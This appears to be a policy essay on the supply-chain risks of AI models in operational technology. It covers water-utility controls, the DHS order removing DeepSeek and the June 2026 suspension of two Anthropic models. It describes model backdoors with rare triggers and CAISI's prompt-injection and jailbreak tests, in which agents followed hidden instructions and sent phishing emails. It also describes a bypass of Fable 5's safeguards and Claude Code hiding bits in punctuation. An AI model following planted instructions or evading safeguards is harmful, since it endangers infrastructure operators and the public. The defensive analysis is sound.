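An operator can limit what a model is able to do without knowing everything it might do. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on doing this in operational technology, co-written with the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance is voluntary, applies to AI from any country and describes no case of a supplier misusing its access. Most of its measures limit the damage from a faulty model as well as a sabotaged one, so an operator can adopt them without first deciding whether to trust the supplier.

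### What the agencies ask of operators

The guidance's four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the job, set up rules and tests for it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. Under the second principle, the agencies advise checking whether an established technology would do before buying anything more complex.

Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, so a utility may acquire a model without having chosen one. Operators are advised to sign contracts that require suppliers to disclose a product's AI features, provide a bill of materials and state where the models run. The contracts should also require suppliers to warn customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice, and to let operators switch AI features off.

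The agencies warn only briefly that foreign businesses may have to act against a customer's interests if their governments direct them to, and they name no country and do not advise against buying abroad. They pay more attention to data. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years, and even short-lived readings, such as water pressure, may remain in a model trained on them.

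Operators should test a model away from the working plant before installing it and keep checking it afterwards. The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators should also decide in advance how poor a model's output must get before the plant returns to ordinary automation.

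NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), which many of the same agencies helped write, gives more detail on networks. It sets goals rather than minimum requirements.

### A pump model for a city of 60,000

Suppose a water utility supplies an average of 500 cubic metres an hour, enough for about 60,000 people at 200 litres a day each. Pumps lift the water to a hilltop tank that holds 6,000 cubic metres, or 12 hours of average use. Small industrial computers called controllers switch the pumps on and off.

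The utility buys a model from a foreign company to cut its electricity bill. The model reads tank levels, flows, weather forecasts and power prices, and recommends a daily schedule for the pumps. It runs on a server in the utility's office network. The supplier sends updates and sometimes logs in to fix problems.

The table shows how seven controls, most of them from the two sets of guidance, apply to this design. The five supplier routes are those described in the opening section: copying data, changing equipment, hidden behaviour, weaknesses that others can exploit, and withdrawing service.

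| Control | What it blocks or limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link out of the plant | Changing plant equipment through the model's server; intruders who exploit weaknesses in that server | Copying data, hidden behaviour, withdrawing service |
| No direct writing to controllers | Changing plant equipment through the model; hidden behaviour that needs no human help | Copying data, bad advice, weaknesses in other equipment, withdrawing service |
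| Fixed limits in separate equipment | The most dangerous results of changed equipment, hidden behaviour or an intrusion | Copying data, harmful settings within the limits, withdrawing service |
| Holding and testing updates | Sudden changes through the update channel | Copying data, hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, withdrawing service; known weaknesses stay open for longer |
| Supplier logins on request, with recording | Copying data or changing equipment through a support account, including a stolen one | Hidden behaviour, changes made by update, weaknesses in other equipment, withdrawing service |
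| Logging outgoing traffic | Copying data, by detecting it; may also reveal an intruder | Copying hidden in permitted traffic, changing equipment, hidden behaviour, withdrawing service |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Withdrawing service; long outages from any cause | Copying data, bad advice that nobody recognises |

### Keeping the model away from the pumps

The strictest one-way link is a data diode, hardware that can carry data in only one direction. Nobody can reverse it by changing a setting, as they could with a firewall. The plant's computers copy their readings through the diode to a second database in a buffer network, and the model reads the copy.

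A diode controls only the direction of data flow, so it will let out whatever data the plant's computers send. Much network software also expects a reply to each message, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping those exchanges.

In this design, an operator gets the recommendations back to the pumps by reading the schedule on an office screen and entering it by hand. NCSC advises against adding a second diode that points inwards and relying on software inside the plant to process what arrives. That software would handle untrusted messages, and a flaw in it could let an attacker through.

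The diode also protects only the connection it is installed on. Hackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed American water systems in July 2026, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a mobile modem, according to CISA's count in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). If one of the city's pump controllers has its own modem, an attacker can bypass the diode.

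Entering the schedule by hand keeps the model from writing to the controllers. The NCSC says analytics systems in general should likewise "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" when an operator has deliberately restricted an AI's permissions, connections and possible harm.

Some controllers also have a physical key switch. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advises utilities to leave the switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the controller's program. That position would not necessarily block changes to ordinary settings, such as the tank level at which a pump starts.

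Fixed limits protect the system if a dangerous setting still gets through. In the example, one float switch starts a pump when the tank falls to 30 percent full, and another stops the pumps at 95 percent. A timer prevents pumps from starting and stopping too often, because sudden changes in flow can burst pipes. The utility should buy these devices from a different company and keep them off the network. If the limits exist only in software that the supplier can update, the supplier can change them.

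### Updates, logins and outgoing traffic

The one-way link makes updates fairly easy to test. The utility can install the new version on a second server, feed it the same readings as the old one for a month, and compare their schedules without affecting the pumps. This should reveal ordinary faults and crude sabotage, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger does not occur during the month (see the section on planted backdoors).

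Holding updates, as Ruter plans to do for its buses, also delays security fixes. The smart-city guide that CISA and its partners issued in 2023 recommends automatic patching where possible, and NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for equipment that an operator chooses not to update. The utility could require the supplier to ship the model separately from the software around it, then install security fixes within days and hold new models for the full month. A saboteur could still hide malicious code in a security fix, but the other controls would confine it to the model's server.

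The model's supplier needs to log in only to that server. The companies that maintain the pumps and controllers may need to reach the plant itself, and a technician cannot make remote repairs over a one-way link. The utility therefore needs a second path, which brings back some of the danger that the diode removed. NCSC recommends opening such a path only when someone needs it. The technician connects to an intermediate computer, which passes the session on to the equipment, so the equipment is never directly on the internet.

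At the utility, an employee approves each session and the intermediate computer records it. The recording shows which files the technician installed, but not what those files will do later. NCSC points out that staff may turn off alarms during maintenance to avoid false alarms, so an attacker who disguises an intrusion as maintenance may go unnoticed.

Logging outbound traffic is most useful when there should be little of it. A model on the utility's own server needs to send its supplier almost nothing, so the utility can list the few permitted destinations, block the rest and investigate any attempt to reach them. Fault reports are a weak point. If the contract allows the server to send them encrypted, the supplier could include tank readings or staff names, and the utility would see only a slightly larger report in the log.

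### When the utility has to run without the model

The best recent evidence on manual operation comes from the July 2026 attacks, which involved no AI and no reported use of a supplier's access. Hackers reached controllers over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, which cut operators off from their own equipment. Some intelligence officials suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed this by early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

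Hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In the city of Braham, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water because the tower usually holds a two-day supply, ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their water and wastewater services running manually, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

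Other utilities in the national campaign did worse. The FBI and EPA received reports of lost pressure and flooding, and found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. CISA said that none of the July attacks had caused significant disruption, but an analyst at WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

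Losing the pump model should be much easier to cope with than losing the controllers. The utility can return to a simple rule, such as starting a pump when the tank is half full and stopping it at 90 percent. Water keeps flowing, but the electricity bill goes up. This fallback works whether the supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders it to stop serving the utility. It requires the utility to maintain the old automation and keep staff who know how to use it. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills.

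A serious crisis might also require the utility to cut every outside connection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend doing this in stages. In their example, an electricity company first stops staff from connecting from home, then stops remote connections from its own offices, and finally cuts the plant off completely. They suggest testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of one may miss something it shares with another. Operators should also identify critical customers in advance, including military sites, and set a target for how much water or power each must receive.

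Isolation is hard to sustain. Isolated systems miss security fixes, and staff have to carry data on portable drives that may be infected. Many utilities would also compete for the same technicians, fuel and chemicals.

### Bad advice within the limits

Even with the seven controls, it is hard to prevent the model from recommending a schedule that breaks no limit and looks sensible but leaves the city poorly prepared at the worst moment.

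Suppose the model recommends letting the tank fall to 35 percent one morning because electricity will be cheaper at midday. The operator accepts because similar advice has saved money before. But the model's maker has timed this schedule to coincide with an attack that stops the pumps. At 35 percent the tank holds 2,100 cubic metres, enough for 4.2 hours at average use. At 90 percent it would have held 5,400 cubic metres, enough for 10.8 hours. Engineers therefore have 6.6 fewer hours to restore the pumps before customers, including a naval base, run out of water.

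The maker could do this without a connection to the plant, because the trigger could be a date or a pattern in the weather or price forecasts that the model receives from outside. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the example shows only what the design would permit.

A simple physical model, which an engineer can run in a spreadsheet, can catch advice based on false claims. The water in a city's tank tomorrow equals the water there today, plus what the pumps add, minus what the city uses. Suppose the tank is 40 percent full at 10 pm, and the supplier's model recommends running one pump overnight and predicts a level of 70 percent by 6 am. The pump delivers 300 cubic metres an hour and the city uses 250 an hour at night. The tank therefore gains 400 cubic metres in eight hours and reaches only about 47 percent, so the prediction is wrong.

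The same spreadsheet would not flag the 35 percent schedule, because the tank really would fall to 35 percent. A second model from another supplier might help. If it recommended 80 percent for the same morning, the difference would prompt someone to ask why. The two models should not be derived from the same model, or they could share a backdoor. They should also use price forecasts from different sources, since one false forecast could distort both recommendations.

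Models sometimes give different advice even when neither has been sabotaged. If two such models differed sharply on one day in 20, the operator would investigate about 18 false alarms a year. That seems manageable for one pump schedule, but less so for a utility with 30 such systems. A patient saboteur could also keep the bad advice just within the range that the utility tolerates.

A more reliable protection is to set a minimum water reserve for the city that the model cannot change. Raising the minimum from 30 to 60 percent would double the worst-case reserve from 3.6 to 7.2 hours. It would also leave the model 46 percent less storage for shifting pumping into cheap hours (2,100 cubic metres instead of 3,900). Raising the minimum only during periods of international tension would cost the utility less but would depend on getting a warning in time.

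### What the controls cost

Requiring a person to enter an AI model's outputs by hand reduces performance by an amount that depends on how often the process needs adjusting. For a pump schedule entered once a day, the loss is almost nothing. A model that adjusts equipment every few seconds would be useless under this rule, so the utility would have to give it direct control within narrow limits or do without it.

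Operators may also get into the habit of approving recommendations without checking them. If the model issued new advice every hour, an operator would have to approve 8,760 recommendations a year. Checking each for five minutes would take 730 hours, a large part of one person's working year, and almost every check would find nothing wrong. An operator who approved everything unread would seem to do the job just as well until a bad recommendation arrived. Checking one daily schedule for 15 minutes would take about 91 hours a year. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors. A utility could also submit a deliberately bad schedule for approval a few times a year, with the fixed limits in place, to see whether anyone rejects it.

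Many suppliers will prefer to run the model in their own cloud. The one-way link, manual entry, fixed limits and manual operation would still work, but the utility could no longer hold updates, supervise the supplier's staff or detect a second copy of its data, because all of that would happen on the supplier's computers. The agencies advise asking for a version that runs on site. Utilities have another reason to insist on this, because CISA's CI Fortify programme, which began in May 2026, tells operators to plan for a crisis in which they cannot rely on telecommunications, the internet or their vendors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

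### How far utilities follow such advice

No published survey appears to measure how many utilities follow the December 2025 guidance. Few may have needed it when the agencies wrote it. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology and only limited use of older kinds of AI. Adoption has probably grown in the two years since.

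Adoption of the older controls is discouragingly low. In 2025 SANS, an American security training company, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals worldwide. Only 13 percent of organisations had fully adopted recording of remote sessions, 8 percent required someone to approve sessions in real time, and 23 percent made remote users go through an intermediate computer, though these groups may overlap. Half of the reported incidents had begun with unauthorised access from outside. The true adoption rates among water utilities could be lower, because the survey covers many industries and people who answer security surveys probably work for organisations that take security fairly seriously.

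American inspectors found similar gaps. In 2024 the EPA, which oversees water security, said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some violations were missing sections in documents, so the figure measures planning better than exposure to hackers. A separate check the same year found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of 1,062 large water systems, about 9 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026).

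Small utilities are the least able to apply these controls. About 40,000 of America's community water systems, or 81 percent, serve 3,300 people or fewer, and the law does not require them to assess their risks. Together they supply only 7 percent of the people on such systems, so an attack on one would rarely matter nationally. But they often depend on outside contractors. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims of the July attacks had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, which may have let the hackers repeat their success from one customer to the next. A foreign supplier whose AI model for pumps ran in hundreds of small towns would have the same advantage.

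Outside help can fix some basic security weaknesses. The EPA identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked with the utilities to correct them, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). Mandating security checks has proved harder. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement that October after opponents argued in court that it had exceeded its powers. Several water associations now support having an independent body set cybersecurity standards under the EPA's oversight. A similar body already sets standards for the electricity grid.

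## The US order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems

The controls on the pump model work no matter who made it, but a government can also rule out a supplier. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model CrowdStrike had tested. DHS ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. It issued the order on 24 July 2026 but did not disclose it until October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

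### What agencies have to do

Agencies had to immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including from approved-product lists and online marketplaces, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). They also had to remove existing products immediately or ask for an exception. The order extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it can cover an American company's software that contains a DeepSeek model.

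An agency seeking an exception had to request it in writing within 60 days of the order's issue, give a "compelling justification", such as harm to mission-critical work, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, part of DHS, decides on the requests. The public notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If the count began on 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a small contractor with a DeepSeek model in its product may have learned of it only in October.

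Until the products are gone, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic, log more activity and flag anything unusual. These steps are not compulsory.

The order applies to the infrastructure that federal civilian agencies run themselves, such as air traffic control and large dams in the western states, except for any national security systems. It does not bind a city water utility or a private power company. It also does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports.

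Texas, New York and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from government devices by mid-February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The governor of Texas said he was protecting critical infrastructure, but banning DeepSeek from state devices does little to control the software that a city's contractor uses.

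A separate law from December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers intelligence agencies. It applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which does not clearly include a downloaded model. It also allows exceptions for research and national security, presumably because the agencies need to study DeepSeek.

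### How an assessment leads to an order

Suppose the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many western dams, wants an AI assistant to answer engineers' questions about maintenance records. Before considering the supplier, an assessor would ask which records the assistant will read, whether it can change anything, and what happens if it fails. An assistant that only answers questions can do less harm than one that can also adjust a dam's gates.

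To judge non-technical risk, the assessor then looks at who owns the supplier and what its home country's law allows. DHS describes DeepSeek as a private company with servers in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide powers to access companies' infrastructure.

An assessor can then run technical tests, such as monitoring the data an app sends and checking whether it is encrypted. The assessor can also test whether a malicious sentence in a maintenance record changes a model's behaviour, but no practical test would reliably find a rare trigger.

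The likely harm depends heavily on how the bureau runs the product. If staff ask DeepSeek's online service 200 questions a day over 250 working days, and one question in 20 contains a sensitive detail such as an unrepaired fault, DeepSeek would receive 2,500 such details a year. A copy downloaded to the bureau's isolated machines would send DeepSeek none, though it could still give bad advice.

The bureau's last step is to choose between mitigation and exclusion. It could block DeepSeek's app but allow a local copy that only gives advice, or it could pick another supplier. The choice depends on how good the alternatives are and whether the bureau can keep the controls working for years.

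The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government make this decision for many agencies at once. An interagency council must first complete a risk assessment, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The council looks for risks of surveillance, denial, disruption or manipulation, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. These risks correspond fairly closely to the supplier routes in the opening section. The council sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, each of whom may issue an order for the systems under their authority. That division probably explains why the DHS order leaves out national security systems.

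The Act lets the supplier respond to the recommendation and challenge an order in a federal appeals court. The Act is not limited to Chinese companies. The first public order under it, in September 2025, covered Acronis, a Swiss software company, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

The government enforces these orders on private companies through its contracts. Contractors must check SAM.gov, a federal website, for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" if one might affect them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40*, by DHS's chief procurement officer, Courtney, sets out the wording for the department's own contracts. A bidder must review the information it already has but does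 not need to carry out an audit. If it finds a prohibited product, it must disclose who made it, what it does and whether there are alternatives. The contracting officer can then seek a waiver or buy from someone else.

### DHS's reasons and the public evidence

Most of DHS's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's app and website, but the order also covers products built on its models. The table shows which reasons would still apply if an agency ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

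| DHS's concern | DeepSeek's app or website | Downloaded model on an agency's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts collect personal details and may track users | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Applies only if the software around the model sends data out |
| The iPhone app has critical flaws | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Possible | Possible |

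The concern about data has the best support. People who use DeepSeek's own service send their prompts to its servers, so the company can read them. The Chinese government's access to those prompts rates only as "possible" on the scale used here. Bot Mutiny's account of the order mentions no case in which Chinese officials obtained an American agency's prompts, though the council also relied on evidence that DHS has not published.

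DHS cited an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, which reported in February 2025 that the app sent some data over the internet unencrypted. An eavesdropper could exploit a flaw like that without DeepSeek's help, and DeepSeek could fix it with an update.

The claim about malware is weaker. A model's parameters cannot run by themselves. The files that come with them may contain programs, but an agency can read or scan these fairly easily. No published test appears to have found a backdoor in the parameters of DeepSeek's models.

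The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulated test environment, some agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details.

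CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, and R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

The result on hidden instructions matters most for infrastructure. If the dam assistant could send messages or open work orders, anyone who could add a sentence to a maintenance record might be able to misuse it. But this is a security weakness rather than a form of supplier access, and a buyer can discover it by testing. A buyer can't tell from the ratio of 12 how often an agent would fail in the buyer's own system. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so an agency deciding today would need to test those. The jailbreak result matters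 less to a utility whose staff don't ask the assistant for malware.

CAISI's evidence therefore supports the argument that an agency should not give R1-0528 access to tools without strong controls, which is a better argument than the one about malware. CrowdStrike's finding that R1 wrote weaker code for some users is less useful as evidence because the attempt to reproduce it failed.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the ban by accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory, said they disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, and promised "all necessary measures" if the US actions substantively harmed China's interests (Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government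 systems* (2026)). Neither ministry's reported reply addressed the app's flaws or DeepSeek's storage of data in China.

### Why a model is harder to remove than a radio

An agency looking for DeepSeek may not know which of the products it uses contain an AI model at all, whereas the Lahore authority knew that the Huawei wireless cards it wanted removed were in the camera cabinets.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of that use is hard to track.

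The committees' chairmen liken the problem to the one posed by Huawei and ZTE, both Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI will be worse, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

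The comparison is accurate for finding a model but less so for replacing one. Technicians have to visit a mobile mast to change its radio, but software that sends questions to a model through a standard interface may need only a new setting, which an engineer could change in an afternoon. The chairmen warn that replacement can take months, which seems plausible for a company that has retrained the model on its own records and has to repeat the training and testing with another one. An agency that has done little customisation should find it much easier.

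Searching for the hash, or fingerprint, of the model's file finds only exact copies, not versions that someone has compressed or trained further. An inspector who has both the original file and the suspect one can compare their parameters to recognize a further-trained version, because further training usually changes most parameters only a little. If the product runs in a vendor's cloud, the inspector can only send it questions and study the answers. Asking which company made the model is unreliable because models sometimes name the wrong one.

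Similar answers don't prove that two models share an origin either, because developers can train one on the other's outputs, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way. A Chinese model might therefore answer like an American one without containing any of its parameters. Bot Mutiny says the DHS order does not cite the accusation.

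### From DeepSeek-R1 to a product with another name

DeepSeek built R1 from its earlier base model, V3, and released it in January 2025. The next month, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776 for anyone to download. Perplexity had trained this version of R1 further to answer questions that Chinese censors restrict. Its name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence, but most of the information in the model still comes from DeepSeek's training.

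Suppose an American software firm compresses Perplexity's R1 1776, trains it on dam maintenance manuals and calls the result Spillway Assistant. A reseller then offers it to the Bureau of Reclamation. The order would almost certainly cover the product, because it contains a DeepSeek model. But the reseller may have only an invoice and a brochure, with no reference to Perplexity or DeepSeek in either. It could search its own records, as the contract requires, and honestly report that it had found nothing.

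A bill of materials could close this gap. Two common formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models. The firm could record the assistant's version, licence and fingerprint, and list R1 1776 as its parent model. The entry for R1 1776 would list DeepSeek-R1 as its parent. With these records, the bureau could find every affected product in minutes once the order arrived.

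The list would be reliable only if the firm filled it in accurately and completely. If the firm left out the parent model, the bureau would see a valid fingerprint for the file but wouldn't know which model it was derived from. The list also wouldn't record a backdoor that the firm didn't know about, and it would go out of date if a cloud vendor switched to another model the following week.

Training on another model's answers further complicates the record. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a version of Llama, so a Chinese company chose the training data for a model that began with parameters from the American company Meta. DHS's order covers that version because DeepSeek released it. If an American firm trained Llama on R1's answers, its product would contain no DeepSeek parameters, and lawyers could argue about whether the firm had used a "DeepSeek implementation".

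*Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that research by Cisco, the American network equipment company, found that a country-of-origin label can obscure the earlier models a model depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them. A label on Spillway Assistant would probably read "United States", which would be accurate about the company selling it but misleading about the model.

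Buyers could require sellers to disclose more than a product's label. The House committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes a federal contract clause that would make contractors disclose every AI system they use to perform the contract. For Spillway Assistant, the bureau would also need the reseller to pass that duty on to the software firm and to ask for the parent models as well as the product's name.

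### Isolated copies, national origin and cost

A downloaded model running on isolated machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, so most of DHS's reasons don't apply to it. An order that banned DeepSeek's hosted service but allowed isolated, tested copies for low-risk work would have fit the public evidence better.

DHS could reply that isolation is hard to maintain. An office might run the model offline for a year and then connect it to email, which would make hidden instructions like those in CAISI's test a practical danger. CISA would have to check such arrangements in many agencies. Isolation also doesn't protect against a backdoor. These are good reasons to ban the model from important systems and to make agencies justify using it elsewhere. The exceptions partly allow for this, because an agency can offer other safeguards with its request.

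The DHS order names only DeepSeek and does not cover other Chinese AI companies, so it does not fully fit another possible criticism, that such bans judge suppliers by their origin. An agency could comply by switching to Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, although the evidence of weaker code for American customers is stronger for that model than for DeepSeek. Alibaba is also subject to Chinese law, so the switch would not remove that concern.

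The clause that Thompson Hine describes avoids this inconsistency by allowing only "American AI systems", with no components that foreign companies developed or control. It would exclude R1 1776 and Qwen3-Coder, but also a French model that had passed every test. Supporters of such a rule can point out that tests cannot rule out a backdoor. That argument is persuasive for a system that controls a dam, but much weaker for one that summarises press releases, where a hidden fault would do little harm. The EU's governments faced a similar choice over solar inverters when they debated whether to list countries or individual suppliers.

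Cheaper models also have value. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that price, easy customisation and strong performance were driving adoption, and that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, one of OpenAI's smaller models cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but it is a closed model, so companies can't run and retrain it on their own machines.

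The price advantage may not last. The committees say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A utility could keep using the copy it had downloaded, but it might have to pay for the next version or do without it.

Removing DeepSeek from government computers also does not stop attackers from using it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service in February 2025. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Banning the model from the banks' own systems would not have prevented this. Banks and water utilities both need better defences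 against anyone who attacks them with it.

A city that follows the federal example still has to choose a replacement. If it replaces an isolated Chinese model with an American cloud service, it no longer has to worry about what DeepSeek may have put in the parameters. But it now sends its questions to a supplier's computers, and the supplier can turn the service off.

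## American AI models as a supplier risk

Foreign customers can quickly lose access to American AI models, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

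### The June 2026 withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

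The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), explains that the letter covered every foreign person worldwide, including those working legally in the United States. Lawyers reported no earlier case of the government enforcing export controls against access to a running AI model, as opposed to chips or model files. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

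The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show a user's nationality, and employees of a dozen nationalities may share one business account. If the company had kept the models running for Americans, it would have risked breaking the order whenever a foreigner logged in.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It tested less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge the decision.

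Suppose a French electricity company had been using Fable 5 to sort 200 security alerts a day. The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 11:21 p.m. Paris time. Buying the model through a big cloud platform would not have helped, because the order applied to the model's maker and the platforms' customers lost access too. The French company would have had no warning and probably no claim under its contract. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, sorting them by hand would have added about 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full shifts, for nearly three weeks.

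The damage was probably small. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier, so few operators are likely to have depended on them yet. Its older models kept working, and the French company could have switched to one of those fairly quickly. The episode is therefore better evidence of what Washington can order than of how much damage such an order would do. Losing all of a supplier's models after years of use would be much worse.

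This was still demonstrated access, because the supplier stopped a service that customers were using. Nothing suggests that Washington meant to harm foreign customers, so the case falls short of demonstrated misuse, though the distinction would matter little to a utility under attack. American owners of Deye inverters had a similar experience in 2024, but the recorded reason was a sales dispute. No comparable order from Beijing to a maker of buses or inverters is known.

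Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the loss of access in June may prove an aberration, since it lasted only weeks and American AI companies increasingly depend on foreign revenue. But they expect governments to restrict access again. They cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let Washington approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

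American utilities may also have to prepare to limit which employees can use a model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI customers as well as developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A utility in Ohio, for example, could have to keep its Canadian engineers from using a model.

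### A hidden marker in Claude Code

On 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned, China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent runs on the programmer's computer, where it can read files and run commands. According to Reuters, the database, which the industry ministry operates, said that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. It told users to uninstall or update those versions.

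The developer Thereallo (2026) had already published the relevant code and described, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, how the program hid a signal in an ordinary sentence. Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but users can route them through another server first by entering a different address. Companies do this to control costs or monitor use, and programmers in China do it to reach American models through intermediaries. China's security ministry had itself warned about this grey market in June, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

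If the user had entered a different address, Claude Code compared the server's name with disguised lists of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers. It also checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, then recorded the results in the punctuation of a sentence that gives the model the date. The apostrophe in "Today's" could take four forms that look almost identical, and the date could contain hyphens or slashes, which makes eight combinations, or three bits of information.

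In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) found the marker in version 2.1.91, the first version in the Chinese database's range, but not in 2.1.90. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so the analysis establishes what the program wrote into a request but not what Anthropic received or did with it.

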